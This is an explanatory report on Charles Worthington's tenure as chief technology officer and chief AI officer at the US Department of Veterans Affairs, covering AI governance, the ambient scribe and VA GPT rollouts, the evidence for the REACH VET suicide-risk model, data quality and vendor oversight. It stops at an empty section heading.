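# Charles Worthington on adopting AI in the US government and managing its risks

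## Worthington's role at the VA and the record of public statements

Charles Worthington is an American software developer who became chief technology officer of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) in 2017 and, in early 2024, also its first chief AI officer. In March 2026 he announced that he was leaving both posts. The VA provides health care and benefits to former members of the armed forces. Its health arm, the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), runs 171 hospitals, according to *Health IT lessons from the VA* in Becker's Hospital Review. A chief AI officer coordinates a federal agency's use of artificial intelligence, promotes its adoption and manages the risks. While Worthington held that post, the VA went from small trials of a chat tool to offering one to every employee, and he explained the department's choices to reporters and to Congress.

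Much of the AI he discussed is older than the chatbots that made the term familiar. Since 2017, the VA has run REACH VET, a program that uses a predictive model to estimate a patient's risk of suicide from facts about their case. In *Artificial Intelligence at VA*, a written statement to Congress, Worthington (2024) also mentioned speech recognition for doctors who dictate their notes and image analysis that helps find polyps during a colonoscopy. Later, the VA began using generative AI, which produces text, images or other content in response to a request.

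Agencies publish a yearly AI use case inventory, which lists the ways they use or are developing AI, and the VA's has grown quickly. Worthington counted more than 100 entries for 2023, 40 of them in operation, and 227 for 2024. The 2025 edition has 367, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s top tech and AI official announces departure*. Carol Harris of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described a steeper increase, from 40 in 2023 to 229 in 2024. Harris was testifying at a September 15, 2025 hearing, transcribed in the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Advancing VA Care Through Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The 40 matches Worthington's count of tools in operation, so the GAO comparison is probably between the working tools in 2023 and the whole list for 2024. The inventory includes pilots as well as systems in daily use, so its size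 is a better measure of how much the VA is doing with AI than of how much the VA benefits from it.

### From the US Digital Service to the VA

Worthington earned a degree from Harvard, built software for private clients and worked as a strategy consultant in the technology and telecom industries. In 2013 he joined the government as a Presidential Innovation Fellow, through a program that brings technologists into federal agencies for limited terms. HealthCare.gov, the government's website for buying health insurance, failed at its launch that autumn. Worthington became a senior adviser to the federal chief technology officer and helped create the US Digital Service in response to the failure, according to FedScoop's *Charles Worthington, top VA tech and AI official, departs agency*. The service, which the Trump administration has since renamed the US DOGE Service, was a White House office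 of engineers and designers who helped agencies build and repair online services. He spent nearly three years there, including a period as acting deputy administrator. His official biography, *Charles Worthington*, which Congress received in September 2025, adds that he co-wrote the service's Digital Services Playbook and led the recruitment of more than 150 engineers, designers and managers from technology companies.

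Worthington moved to the VA in May 2017. For most of the next seven years he worked mainly on ordinary software: a relaunched VA.gov in November 2018, a mobile app in 2021, and the shift of the department's systems to commercial cloud services. By his account, the VA had no office of the chief technology officer when he arrived, and the office had more than 100 engineers, designers, architects and product managers when he left.

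He announced that departure on LinkedIn on March 12, 2026. MeriTalk (2026) reported that George Waddington would become acting chief technology officer four days later and that Kimberly McManus, Worthington's deputy for AI, would act as chief AI officer. In the post, Worthington wrote that he had helped expand access to generative AI from under 1 percent of VA employees to all of them in a single year, and had helped give 110,000 clinicians decision support tools. He also credited AI document processing with helping VHA clear a backlog of 70,000 applications. These are a departing official's own figures, and the first two count people with access to a tool, who may far outnumber those who relied on it.

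### What the chief AI officer could and could not do

Worthington held the AI post in addition to the technology post. In October 2024, he said in Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s head of AI sees his role as a ‘bridge’ to future use* that he still reported to the VA's chief information officer and that about five full-time employees on his team worked on AI. Becker's Hospital Review put the department's total technology staff at more than 8,000. The 2024 inventory listed about 45 use cases for each of the five AI employees, too many for them to follow each one closely.

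A department memo set out Worthington's duties, which he summarized as advising the VA's leaders on AI, coordinating its AI activities through a governance council, and "a general kind of coordinating role." The council was new and had met twice by June 2024, when he described it in FedScoop's *VA’s technical infrastructure is ‘on pretty good footing,’ CAIO and CTO says*. His duties, as he summarized them, did not include command over the AI teams elsewhere in the department. Those teams mattered because VHA accounted for 82 percent of the VA's AI use cases by September 2025.

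VHA also had its own AI leaders. Gil Alterovitz, VHA's chief AI officer and director of its National Artificial Intelligence Institute, appeared with Worthington at two House hearings in early 2024. By that October, VHA had moved some of the institute's capabilities into a new Digital Health Office. Worthington told Nextgov/FCW that this group helped choose uses, ran pilots, and would play "a big role in the governance and risk management" of AI in health care. People outside his own team were therefore responsible for much of the work of controlling clinical AI.

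Lawmakers had already questioned whether such a loose arrangement could work. At a hearing on February 15, 2024, Mariannette Miller-Meeks, a physician who chaired the House subcommittee on veterans' health, said that VHA's efforts were fragmented and that regional networks' projects sometimes duplicated work done elsewhere in VHA (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, *Artificial Intelligence at VA*, 2025). The VA's Inspector General, an independent internal watchdog, later reached a similar view of the arrangement at the top, writing that VHA's uses of AI in health care were "driven by an informal collaboration" between the institute's leaders and the chief AI officer (quoted in Briefly, *VHA lacks 'formal mechanism' for mitigating clinical AI chatbot risks, watchdog says*). When Worthington spoke of what "we" were doing with AI, he was often describing the work of people he did not manage.

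The office had some control over the VA's use of AI. It helped run the governance council, and the VA reviewed each AI use case at department level under White House rules. Every system also needed an authority to operate, the formal approval that follows a security and privacy review, before it could handle veterans' data. Worthington stressed in September 2025 that AI systems went through this approval "just like any other system would." The department already knew how to run these controls, but they predate software that produces a best guess instead of a fixed answer. Worthington had told FedScoop a year earlier that existing processes for governing technology do not fit AI in quite the same way, and that methods for checking that AI systems work were still in development.

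Budget and staffing also limited what Worthington could do. Asked in June 2024 about hiring AI experts while the administration proposed to cut the technology budget, he replied, "I wish we could do more." In September 2025, Nikki Budzinski, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees VA technology, pointed out that the department had no confirmed chief information officer, the official to whom Worthington reported, and that its technology office planned to cut at least 20 percent of its staff.

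### The federal rules behind the interviews

The chief AI officer's post exists because of an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. GovCIO Media's *VA Taps CTO Charles Worthington With Dual AI Chief Role* noted that it was the first order to require all federal agencies to name such an official. In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets the rules for AI in federal agencies, issued memorandum M-24-10. It told agencies how to govern their AI and asked for extra safeguards wherever a system could affect people's rights or safety. In April 2025, under President Trump, OMB replaced it with M-25-21, which put more weight on speed of adoption but kept the chief AI officers and a separate category for riskier uses. That category is now called high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant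 effects on people's rights, health or safety. A tool that tidies the wording of a routine email falls outside the definition, while a score that largely determines which patients get a follow-up call could well fall inside it. In cases between these, it is debatable when an output becomes a "principal basis" for a decision by a doctor or claims official.

Harris testified that 64 percent of the VA's 229 AI use cases that GAO counted for 2024, or roughly 147, were high-impact, and that the share within VHA was 72 percent. The 2024 inventory predates the term, so Harris was presumably applying it to uses that the VA had marked under the earlier rules as affecting rights or safety.

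An internal email suggests that Worthington welcomed the rule change. In the email, which the Department of Veterans Affairs (2025) released in a batch of records, he told colleagues that a new memo, most likely M-25-21, "gives us clear direction." He promised to refocus his office on helping the owners of AI projects meet its "streamlined requirements," to look for ways to speed up the most promising projects, and to keep holding weekly office hours for questions. In this account, his job looks more like support than regulation. In September 2025 the VA was still working toward the requirements, according to Harris, and Budzinski thought the hearing might be premature because the department had not yet published some of the policies due to be discussed.

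### The record of statements

Worthington was using the new title by January 29, 2024, when he introduced himself as chief AI officer at a House hearing on privacy (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, *The Future of Data Privacy and Artificial Intelligence at VA*, 2025). GovCIO Media incorrectly placed the first public mention of the title at the February hearing, two weeks later.

The statements since then differ in how much of Worthington's own wording they keep. Hearing transcripts include questions and answers at length. FedScoop and Nextgov/FCW also published questions and answers, but edited them for length and clarity, while MeriTalk used quotations in a news article. Healthcare IT News ran an interview, which Gamble (2025) summarized in *VA CTO* on June 10, 2025. The last interview in the series was a podcast recorded before an audience for Veterans Day, and Washington AI Network's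 *Charles Worthington, Veterans Affairs CTO and Chief AI Officer* (2025) has excerpts from it.

| Date | Source | Kind of source | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 29, 2024 | House Committee on Veterans' Affairs | Testimony on data privacy and AI | For the VA |
| February 15, 2024 | House Committee on Veterans' Affairs | Testimony on AI in health care, with a written statement | For the VA |
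| June 2024 | FedScoop | Edited question-and-answer interview | VA official, with some personal opinion |
| October 2024 | Nextgov/FCW | Edited question-and-answer interview | VA official, with some personal opinion |
| March 2025 | MeriTalk | News article based on an interview | VA official, with some personal forecasts |
| June 2025 | Healthcare IT News | Trade press interview | VA official |
| September 15, 2025 | House Committee on Veterans' Affairs | Testimony on AI in VA care | For the VA |
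| November 10, 2025 | Washington AI Network | Live podcast interview | VA official, with some personal opinion |
| March 12, 2026 | LinkedIn post, quoted by MeriTalk | Farewell message | Personal |

Worthington's pronouns are a poor guide to whether he is giving his own view or the department's. In January 2024 he told the House "I believe" that AI represents a generational shift in how computer systems will work. Seventeen days later the same sentence appeared in his written statement, but began with "VA believes." Prepared remarks give the department's position even when they are in the first person. His unscripted answers are a better guide to his own view. A heading in the February statement calls the VA a federal leader in AI, but when Julia Brownley, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked how it compared with private health care and teaching hospitals, Worthington said that "in my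 opinion" it was "right in the middle of the pack." Both can be true, since the heading compares the VA with other agencies and Brownley had asked about other health systems. The spoken answer is still more candid, and Carolyn Clancy, a senior VHA official testifying alongside him, promptly revised it slightly upward.

Worthington's official statements also changed with the administration. In both hearings of early 2024 he said the VA was taking "a measured approach." In September 2025 he said it would "aggressively deploy" AI while keeping strong controls. Governance came first among the four priorities he gave FedScoop in June 2024 and last among the five he gave Congress in September 2025. The order of a list is weak evidence, and Worthington had already described the VA as "pretty aggressively piloting" AI note-taking tools in 2024, so the contrast may reflect the new administration's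 vocabulary as much as any change in practice.

Worthington's personal view of where the technology was heading changed little. In June 2024 he complained that most AI tools sat in "a different window" from the systems people worked in, and called joining the two one of the biggest challenges of the next ten years. That October he said he expected AI to become a normal part of most software within a decade. In March 2025, under a different president, he told MeriTalk that chatting with AI in a separate browser tab was probably temporary. He also predicted in that interview that most federal employees would have generative AI within three to five years. About 4,000 people at the VA were using the department's own chat tool at the time, and six months later every employee had access.

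## Choosing, building and buying AI tools, and training the staff who use them

Worthington advised adopting AI by starting with a problem and then looking for technology. In Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s head of AI sees his role as a ‘bridge’*, he called this the best way to approach "any sort of tech rollout." The VA would take one of its most important problems, ask which technology might help, and acquire a tool if it needed one. Gamble reported much the same advice from a June 2025 interview with Worthington. In September 2025, Worthington told the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs that the VA used structured pilots to decide what to buy and what to deploy across the department.

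### From clinician burnout to the ambient scribe

Worthington's main example was burnout among clinicians, which the VA hoped to ease by cutting their paperwork. That led the department to the ambient scribe, a tool that transcribes the conversation during a medical visit, drafts a clinical note from the transcript and can suggest medical codes. If it works well, the clinician types less and spends more of the visit facing the patient.

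The VA did not follow the method neatly when it sought an AI scribe. Carolyn Clancy of VHA told the House in February 2024 that VA teams had looked at one company's product in June 2023. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 then required the VA to hold AI competitions, known as tech sprints. The department launched one with two tracks, one for tools that document medical visits and one for tools that extract information from paper records. According to Worthington's written statement, the VA allotted nearly $1 million for contracts and licenses and planned to offer another $1 million in prizes. A competition among AI products can identify a good scribe without showing whether extra staff or shorter forms would reduce burnout more.

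Clancy said the VA would try the scribes in its simulation center in Orlando so that staff could work out how to fit them into a visit. MeriTalk described the scribe as a pilot in March 2025, and in September Worthington announced a pilot at 10 sites, to begin that fall. In February 2026, more than two and a half years after the first look, the VA Office of Inspector General finished collecting evidence for its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), which reports that VHA was still piloting the tool at that point.

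Gil Alterovitz, then VHA's chief AI officer, described the usual route for AI projects at the January 2024 hearing of the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs. A sprint produced a result in 90 days, a few of the results were piloted at up to four medical centers, and the VA then tried to scale up what worked. His institute was involved in 15 to 20 projects at the time, but he put the number in use across the VA's network at only "maybe like three."

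A pilot can only guide a purchase if the VA decides beforehand what result would count as success. When Nikki Budzinski asked about this in September 2025, Evan Carey, acting director of VHA's National Artificial Intelligence Institute, said the VA would look at how users accepted the scribe, what veterans thought of it, whether they still trusted their care, and how well the tool performed. Budzinski asked for targets on clinician burden, and Carey said the VA was measuring it but he would have to supply the specifics later. Those targets matter most because the VA chose the scribe to reduce that burden. Budzinski also worried that the pilot would add work, because clinicians would have to explain the tool to patients, check its accuracy and report its mistakes. Tom Barrett, the subcommittee's chairman, said scribes save providers two or three hours a week on average, but he gave no source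 and did not say whether the figure accounts for time spent checking drafts.

The last step in the method was to settle on one product. Worthington told the House that the VA needed room to experiment, but that once it had committed to a product, it did not want every medical center buying its own version. Morgan Luttrell, a Republican on the subcommittee, doubted that the department could work this way. He described the VA's 172 facilities as separate silos and said that some had told him they were not ready for AI, as FedScoop's *VA leader eyes ‘aggressive deployment’ of AI as watchdog warns of challenges* reported. Worthington conceded that standardizing systems was a challenge but said that, in his personal opinion, the VA could not wait. He proposed standard tools and templates that every site could use. The VA Office of Inspector General found that VHA's offices and field staff could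 still develop or acquire AI without formal approval from Worthington's team or from the institute.

### Building and buying

Worthington expected the VA to build some AI tools and buy others. In June 2024 he told FedScoop that the department needed people who could buy and build AI, and infrastructure that would let it build tools or "just buy and run" them. In the same interview he spoke well of using commercial products "where that makes sense," but he was describing the VA's move to cloud software over the previous decade, and he did not explain when commercial products make sense for AI. He does not appear to have given a rule for choosing between building and buying, in these interviews or before Congress. The problem-first method does not provide one either, because it helps the VA decide what kind of tool it needs but not who should make it.

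The department seems to have generally bought tools when a finished product was already on the market, as with medical devices, and built them when they depended mainly on its own records. By February 2024 it had spent about $19 million on GI Genius, which helps doctors find polyps during a colonoscopy, and had deployed it at 106 facilities, at about $180,000 per facility. REACH VET, the suicide-risk program, relies on a model that draws on data from all the VA's medical centers, and no vendor could have sold the VA an equivalent off the shelf.

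A tool built in-house needs staff to maintain it, while licensing costs for a purchased tool rise as more people use it. Worthington told Congress that the VA struggled to match those costs to its technology budget. Federal security rules for cloud services also narrow the choice of sellers, because many health technology companies do not know the rules well. Charles Rockefeller, a co-founder of the health software company CuraPatient, testified in February 2024 that his firm had spent more than two years on certification under them.

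The VA's two chat tools show that the line between building and buying can be blurred. VA GPT is the VA's own general-purpose chat tool for employees, while Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat is a commercial product. FedScoop's *VA staffers are piloting two chatbots for internal use* covered an early stage of this work, when Worthington's technology office was testing two internal chat interfaces. The VA later offered both VA GPT and Copilot Chat to its staff and allowed them to enter patient information in either. Neither was designed for clinical work. During the Inspector General's review, neither could search the web, so their information was out of date, but VHA later reported that Copilot Chat could do so.

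VA GPT probably runs on an outside company's language model. Worthington testified that large cloud companies typically supply the models the VA uses, in versions that run inside a protected area. If this is true of VA GPT, the VA built the interface and safeguards around the model. Offering both VA GPT and Copilot Chat, which are similar tools, seems to conflict with his preference for one product across the department. There may be good reasons to offer both, such as price or having a fallback, but Worthington's September 2025 testimony did not mention Copilot Chat, and the Inspector General did not compare the tools' cost or accuracy.

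Worthington also warned that the VA would have less and less control over the choice. AI was coming "whether we are ready or not," he told Luttrell, because vendors would build it into nearly everything the department bought. He had already said in February 2024 that vendors were adding AI features to existing products bit by bit. This makes the problem-first method harder to apply. If a scheduling program gains an AI feature in a routine update, nobody at the VA has picked a problem for it to solve, so staff have to start from the feature and decide whether they want it.

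### Fitting AI into existing systems

Even a well-chosen tool may go unused if it sits outside the software where people do their work. Worthington gave FedScoop the example of a predictive model, which takes in facts about a case and usually returns a number. To be useful, the number has to reach the right person, in the program they already have open, before they make a decision. Chat tools have a similar problem, because the user has to copy text into one window, wait for an answer and copy it back into another.

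The VA has about a thousand systems, some of them decades old and hard to change, so connecting AI to them is slow. A chat tool like VA GPT avoids most of that work, which helps explain how it could reach every employee before the scribe's 10-site pilot had begun. Having few connections to other systems also limits what VA GPT can do. Worthington's written testimony described its uses as basic administrative tasks, such as drafting emails and summarizing documents.

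AI tools are hardest to adopt when they have to work with health records. At the January 2024 hearing, Worthington said that an AI product rarely "would live by itself" and that the VA would need to test new models with two record systems: VistA, which the VA developed itself, and its commercial replacement from Oracle, which had reached only four or five sites. Alterovitz added that even an extra password can interrupt a clinician's work, and that data can go missing between systems. A month later he told lawmakers that the VA was well ahead in AI-assisted medical devices but still looking for efficient ways to adopt tools that needed complicated connections between systems. Gregory Murphy, a urologist and member of Congress, doubted that clinicians could take on AI while they were still learning the new record system. Worthington agreed that AI had to reduce clicks and not give providers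 one more thing to open.

By September 2025 he could point to some progress, as the VA had invested in a way to deliver AI-assisted decision support tools, bought or built, to every site that used VistA. Chat tools remained separate, which staff elsewhere in government also disliked. When the General Services Administration (GSA) surveyed its employees about its own chat tool in mid-2025, 52 percent chose its lack of integration with their existing work as a drawback, more than any other option.

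Worthington's forecast that AI would become an ordinary part of most software follows from this problem. If he is right, chief AI officers will have less to do as a separate group. He described their job as a bridge to that period, during which the government would have to update its rules for managing technology. He did not think the VA or anyone else had made much progress. In his farewell post, which Nextgov/FCW quoted, he wrote that the deep integration of AI into important systems "has barely begun."

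### Training staff and hiring experts

Worthington thought that discussions of the AI workforce focused too much on specialists who can create AI systems. Existing staff were the larger group, and they needed to learn how to use the tools and where the tools fail. As early as January 2024, he told the House that this meant engaging with anyone who used VA software and explaining what a system had done and why. He was answering a question from Sheila Cherfilus-McCormick, a Democrat whose aides had visited an office that used software to help process benefits claims and found that employees disagreed about how useful it was. Worthington did not know that project well enough to say how the VA collected the employees' feedback.

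The VA's human resources leaders had drawn up an AI workforce blueprint by October 2024, and Worthington said the department would experiment with the approaches in it. For the chat tools, the VA provided general training, tip sheets and presentations. Employees also learned from one another on an online forum for VA GPT that Worthington's team hosted. According to the VA Office of Inspector General, the forum had 10,997 active users but only 1,303 posts and replies over 90 days in late 2025 and early 2026, so most users were presumably there to read. General training suits someone who wants help with an email, but it does little to prepare a nurse to summarize a patient's history, a use that the Inspector General later examined.

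Worthington told Congress that having AI experts on staff would make the VA "a better purchaser" of AI. A department that buys most of its tools still needs people who can test a vendor's claims and connect the product to its own systems. He recruited some of these experts through the Presidential Innovation Fellows, the program that had brought him into government, and the US Digital Corps, which places early-career technologists in federal agencies. He told MeriTalk that he wanted leading AI experts to spend part of their careers in public service. That is realistic for an employer that cannot match the pay of technology companies, but it means the VA has to keep replacing people who leave.

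The department was losing technology staff while he tried to do this. Carol Harris of GAO testified in September 2025 that the VA's technology office had lost 931 employees and had requested almost $300 million less for fiscal year 2026 than for the year before. Her more basic complaint was that the VA did not fully know what skills its technology staff had, so it could not work out which ones it lacked. In its summary of the testimony, GAO's *Veterans Affairs* (2025) listed buying generative AI tools and developing an AI workforce among the difficulties the VA itself had reported.

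Budzinski asked Worthington whether the VA could take on more AI with the money and staff it had. He replied that it had the resources for "high-impact AI, but it is a tough environment," in which every project competed with the others, and that the VA would have to prioritize whatever helped veterans most. His answer is weak evidence that the resources were sufficient, because an official testifying for a department can hardly attack its budget request. But in his written statement, he named retaining AI experts as a challenge and gave the cost of AI tools as one reason for Congress to fund the VA in full.

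### How well the reported benefits hold up

Worthington's main evidence that the tools were worth having came from surveys of VA GPT users, which the VA repeated as the tool spread. MeriTalk reported the latest figures from the AI inventory the department released in January 2026.

| Date | Users of VA GPT | What users reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | About 4,000, up from about 1,000 | 72 percent said it made them more efficient | MeriTalk |
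| September 2025 | More than 85,000, with access for all staff | 2.5 hours saved a week on average; more than 80 percent more efficient; 73 percent better able to use their professional skills; 68 percent more satisfied with their jobs | House Committee on Veterans' Affairs |
| January 2026 | More than 95,000 | 2 to 3 hours saved a week on average; more than 70 percent more satisfied with their jobs | MeriTalk |

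These surveys covered users of VA GPT. Worthington did not say how many answered, how the VA chose them, or how they compared with colleagues who did not use the tool. Employees who tried it once and found it useless are less likely to be included than regular users. The hours saved are also the users' own estimates, and people are not very good at judging how long a task would have taken without help.

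If all 85,000 users saved 2.5 hours a week, the total would be 212,500 hours, equal to the work of about 5,300 full-time employees. If only the most enthusiastic tenth saved that much and the rest saved nothing, it would be about 530. Because the VA expanded access in stages, it could have tested the estimate by comparing employees who already had the tool with similar ones who were still waiting for it. Worthington promised in March 2025 to keep measuring as the rollout continued, but he cited no such comparison when he testified in September.

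The VA's figures are also hard to reconcile with one another. ExecutiveGov reported that, according to the VA's AI strategy, early pilots saved some users up to 10 hours a month. The average in Worthington's testimony, 2.5 hours a week, comes to nearly 11 hours a month, slightly above the strategy's upper limit. The pilots included GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, whose users at the VA reported saving more than eight hours a week by September 2025. In June 2026, MeriTalk quoted another VA official giving an average of eight hours for software development. The tools may have improved after the pilots, or the VA may have asked different people different questions.

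The colonoscopy figure has a more definite problem. Doctors use colonoscopies to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and remove them early. In September 2025 Worthington testified that AI-assisted devices had increased adenoma detection rates by 21 percent. Six months earlier, MeriTalk had described what is almost certainly the same VA study, but it reported that the *odds* of detection rose by 21 percent and the detection rate rose by about four percentage points.

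Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If doctors find an adenoma in 30 of every 100 patients without the device, the odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Increasing the odds by 21 percent brings them to about 0.52, which is a detection rate of about 34 percent (0.52 divided by 1.52). The device would then find adenomas in about four more patients per 100. The testimony implies that the detection rate itself rises by 21 percent, which would bring it to just over 36 percent, or about six more patients per 100.

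The starting rate of 30 percent is only an illustration. Neither Worthington nor MeriTalk named the study or gave its actual rate, and the two published numbers fit a starting rate of about 28 percent or about 68 percent. The device would have raised detection by roughly 14 percent in relative terms from the lower rate, but by only 6 percent from the higher one. Four more patients per 100 is still a worthwhile gain for a health system that had used GI Genius in more than 100,000 colonoscopies by early 2024. But a vendor could easily confuse odds with rates in its own favor, and an in-house expert should be able to catch that mistake.

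Worthington also made a stronger claim about the benefits of extra detection in his spoken testimony than in his written statement. He wrote that higher detection is associated with fewer late-stage cancers and lower mortality, but he testified that the devices were reducing both. Establishing that would take years of patient follow-up.

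## Preparing data and holding vendors to account

Worthington was more positive about the state of the VA's data than the lawmakers who questioned him. At the September 2025 hearing of the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, Morgan Luttrell told him that veterans' records were siloed by hospital. Worthington answered that the VA did have siloed systems, "although our health data is pretty consolidated." He also accepted that systems differ somewhat between hospitals.

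Consolidated records can still be inconsistent. At the January 2024 hearing of the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, Sheila Cherfilus-McCormick said the VA's move to a new record system had drawn attention to a problem with its health data, most of which did not follow the standard definitions. She asked how this affected the output of AI, and Worthington said he was not familiar with the issue. If one hospital uses a code for missed appointments that another uses for cancelled ones, a model trained on both sets of records will treat the two events as the same, even if the records are stored in one warehouse.

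### REACH VET and the central warehouse

When Luttrell asked whether the VA really wanted to bring its data together, Worthington pointed to REACH VET, a suicide-risk model the VA had built on records gathered in a central data warehouse.

The original version used 61 variables for each patient. The main kinds were personal characteristics, diagnoses, use of health care, medication and earlier suicide attempts, according to McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues' *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (2021). An early design had used 381 variables, but Ronald Kessler, a professor of health care policy at Harvard, found that a shorter list worked better, according to Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025). Extra variables improve a model's predictions up to a point, after which the model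 starts to fit chance patterns in the old data. The VA ran the model once a month for everyone who had received VHA care in the previous two years.

The model uses logistic regression. It multiplies each fact by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum into the patient's probability of dying by suicide in the next 30 days. The VA then ranks the patients at each facility and flags the top 0.1 percent. Because the cutoff is relative, a patient flagged at one facility might not be flagged at another with more high-risk patients.

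A flag starts a review of the patient's care. A coordinator at the facility sees the patient's name on a dashboard and contacts the right clinician, who reconsiders the treatment plan and tries to reach the veteran. Evan Carey of VHA told the House that a person first reviews the information and "decides if outreach is necessary." Clinicians tried to contact 43 percent of flagged patients in March 2017 and 99 percent in September 2021, according to McCarthy's *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*.

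### Evidence for fewer suicide attempts

Worthington testified that REACH VET had identified over 130,000 veterans since 2017 (nearly 135,500 in his written statement) and was reducing suicide attempts. Both figures count veterans whom the model flagged, and the VA did not reach all of them. In March 2017, clinicians reached 2,024 of 6,334 flagged patients, about a third. By September 2021, they succeeded in 89 percent of their attempts to reach patients.

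The claim about suicide attempts rests mainly on the 2021 study by McCarthy and colleagues, most of whom worked for the VA. The model picks people partly for a recent attempt or hospital visit, and many of them would have improved anyway, so the researchers used comparison groups instead of only comparing flagged patients before and after the flag. Among flagged patients, the share with a documented attempt fell by 10 percentage points between the six months before the flag and the six months after. Among patients just below the cutoff, it fell by 4 points, a difference of 6 points. The researchers then ran the model on records from 2014 and 2015, before the program existed, and found a difference of 4 points between the equivalent groups. Subtracting that from 6 gives their unadjusted estimate of the program's effect, 2 points. After adjusting for age and sex, they estimated the effect at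 5 points.

This supports what Worthington told Congress, though not conclusively. The study was not a randomized trial, and its estimate more than doubled when the researchers adjusted for just two characteristics. It also counted only attempts that VA sites recorded. Staff who watch flagged patients more closely may record more of their attempts, in which case the true benefit would be larger than estimated.

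Researchers have not found a matching fall in deaths. The 2021 study found no link between the program and suicide over six months. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed patients for up to two years and also found no link. Their central estimates put suicide risk 25 percent higher with the program after 12 months and 8 percent lower after 24, but both were compatible with no effect. They calculated that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10 percent difference over a year, several times as many as they had, so the program may still save some lives. David Shulkin, who was VA secretary when it began, told Government Executive that later research had shown that it saved lives, a stronger claim than either study supports. Worthington claimed only that there were fewer attempts.

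One reason may be that the model misses most of the people who die by suicide. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction*, applied the original version to five months of 2018. It flagged about 6,300 of 6.3 million patients each month. On average, 3.4 of the flagged patients died by suicide within 30 days, compared with 179 among all patients, so about 98 percent of the deaths were among people the model had not flagged. The list was long enough to include all 179, so its length does not explain the misses. Flagged patients were still 19 times as likely to die by suicide as everyone else, and suicide is hard to predict. Kessler thought the VA could find three times as many of the people who die by suicide, for the same money, by applying a different model to patients who had recently been in the hospital.

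The VA switched to a second version of the model in June 2025, three months before Worthington testified. Its developers used records of more than 7 million veterans and 650 predictors, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reported that the new version takes account of military sexual trauma and partner violence and no longer uses race or ethnicity. The studies of attempts, deaths and accuracy all concern the first version, so Worthington was citing results from a model the VA had already replaced.

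### Whether to unify the data first

Earlier in the same hearing, Luttrell had asked whether the VA needed to get its sites communicating before it deployed AI, or could do both in parallel. "In my personal opinion, we cannot wait," Worthington said, because AI was arriving inside the products the VA bought anyway. FedScoop quoted him without the words "In my personal opinion," which made a personal view look like the department's position.

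Sid Ghatak, an adviser to an AI industry association and a former federal official, told Luttrell that bad data was the main reason technology projects fail. Organizations have more data, in more places, than they realize, and the same item can mean different things in different places. Ghatak wanted a department-wide effort with money and backing from its leaders. But he wrote in his statement that at the organizations he had seen, the work of gathering and cleaning the data would have been "enormous and cost-prohibitive." If that is also true of the VA, waiting until the data is ready could delay projects indefinitely.

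Mohammad Ghassemi, who teaches computer science at Michigan State University, also said that responsible use had to start with unifying the data, so that it is represented in a single way and an AI tool built for one system could work in another. But he pointed out that AI can help with this, for example by matching columns that have different names but hold the same information. This weakens the case for unifying the data before using any AI, since the VA would need some AI to prepare the data for the rest. Staff would still have to check the matches, because if the software confused two units of measurement for a blood test, the error would carry over into every tool that used the result.

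Whether the data should be prepared first probably depends on the tool. VA GPT can draft an email without a unified health record, so the VA would have gained little by holding it back. REACH VET needed the data warehouse first, so Worthington's own example supports Ghatak and Ghassemi on tools that draw conclusions from patients' records. Even a good warehouse does not make such tools available everywhere. When Luttrell asked whether a VA clinic in Conroe, Texas, could query all that data about one patient's condition, Worthington replied that "it gets complicated quickly," because uses differ in how connected they are.

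### How the VA checks a vendor

Tom Barrett, the subcommittee's chairman, asked how the VA made sure companies obeyed contract terms that bar them from reusing veterans' data. Worthington began by saying that "there is not a second set of rules for AI systems." Some of the controls that AI systems share with other systems give the VA much firmer assurance than others.

The security and privacy review is the strongest check on vendors. Worthington told the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs in a written statement in January 2024 that independent assessors test a vendor's hardware and software before deployment, and that vendors have no part in the audits or in judging the risk. But the assessors can only test the current version, and a vendor may add AI features later. The reviews also require staff, and Carol Harris of GAO testified in 2025 that the VA had reported needing more privacy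 officers.

Vendors must also agree to the VA's requirements and attest that they meet them. In February 2024, Worthington told Congress that clear expectations would be critical for the private companies that create much of the AI the government wants. An attestation puts those expectations on record and makes it harder for a company to claim it didn't know about them, but it doesn't prove that the company meets them.

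An official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and, if so, grants the authority to operate. This approval does not show that an AI tool gives correct answers, which the VA has to test separately, or that the vendor will keep its promises.

The contract governs what happens to the data after that. When a company helps the VA train a model, Worthington said, the contract lets the company use protected health information only for the contracted purpose. Training often takes place in computing environments the VA runs, where the VA can control access itself. If the data sits on a vendor's own systems, the VA depends more heavily on the contract.

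The large language models behind chat tools run inside the VA's protected area of the cloud, and Worthington said these versions meet government security standards. Here too, he said the vendor attests that its environment meets the VA's requirements. The federal certification process for cloud services should provide some outside scrutiny.

Worthington did not fully answer Barrett's question. He described checks before a system goes live and promises about what the vendor will do afterward, but no audit that would catch a company reusing the data. Barrett also asked whether a vendor could take what it had learned from the VA's records and use it elsewhere. A limit on the use of health information clearly covers the records, but it may not cover a model that has learned from them. When Barrett objected to companies that profit from the data and give the VA nothing in return, Worthington said,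 "We agree," but did not propose a remedy. Barrett finally asked whether the VA deletes the ambient scribe's recordings after transcription. Worthington said there were procedures for this but that he did not have the details with him.

### Penalties and consent

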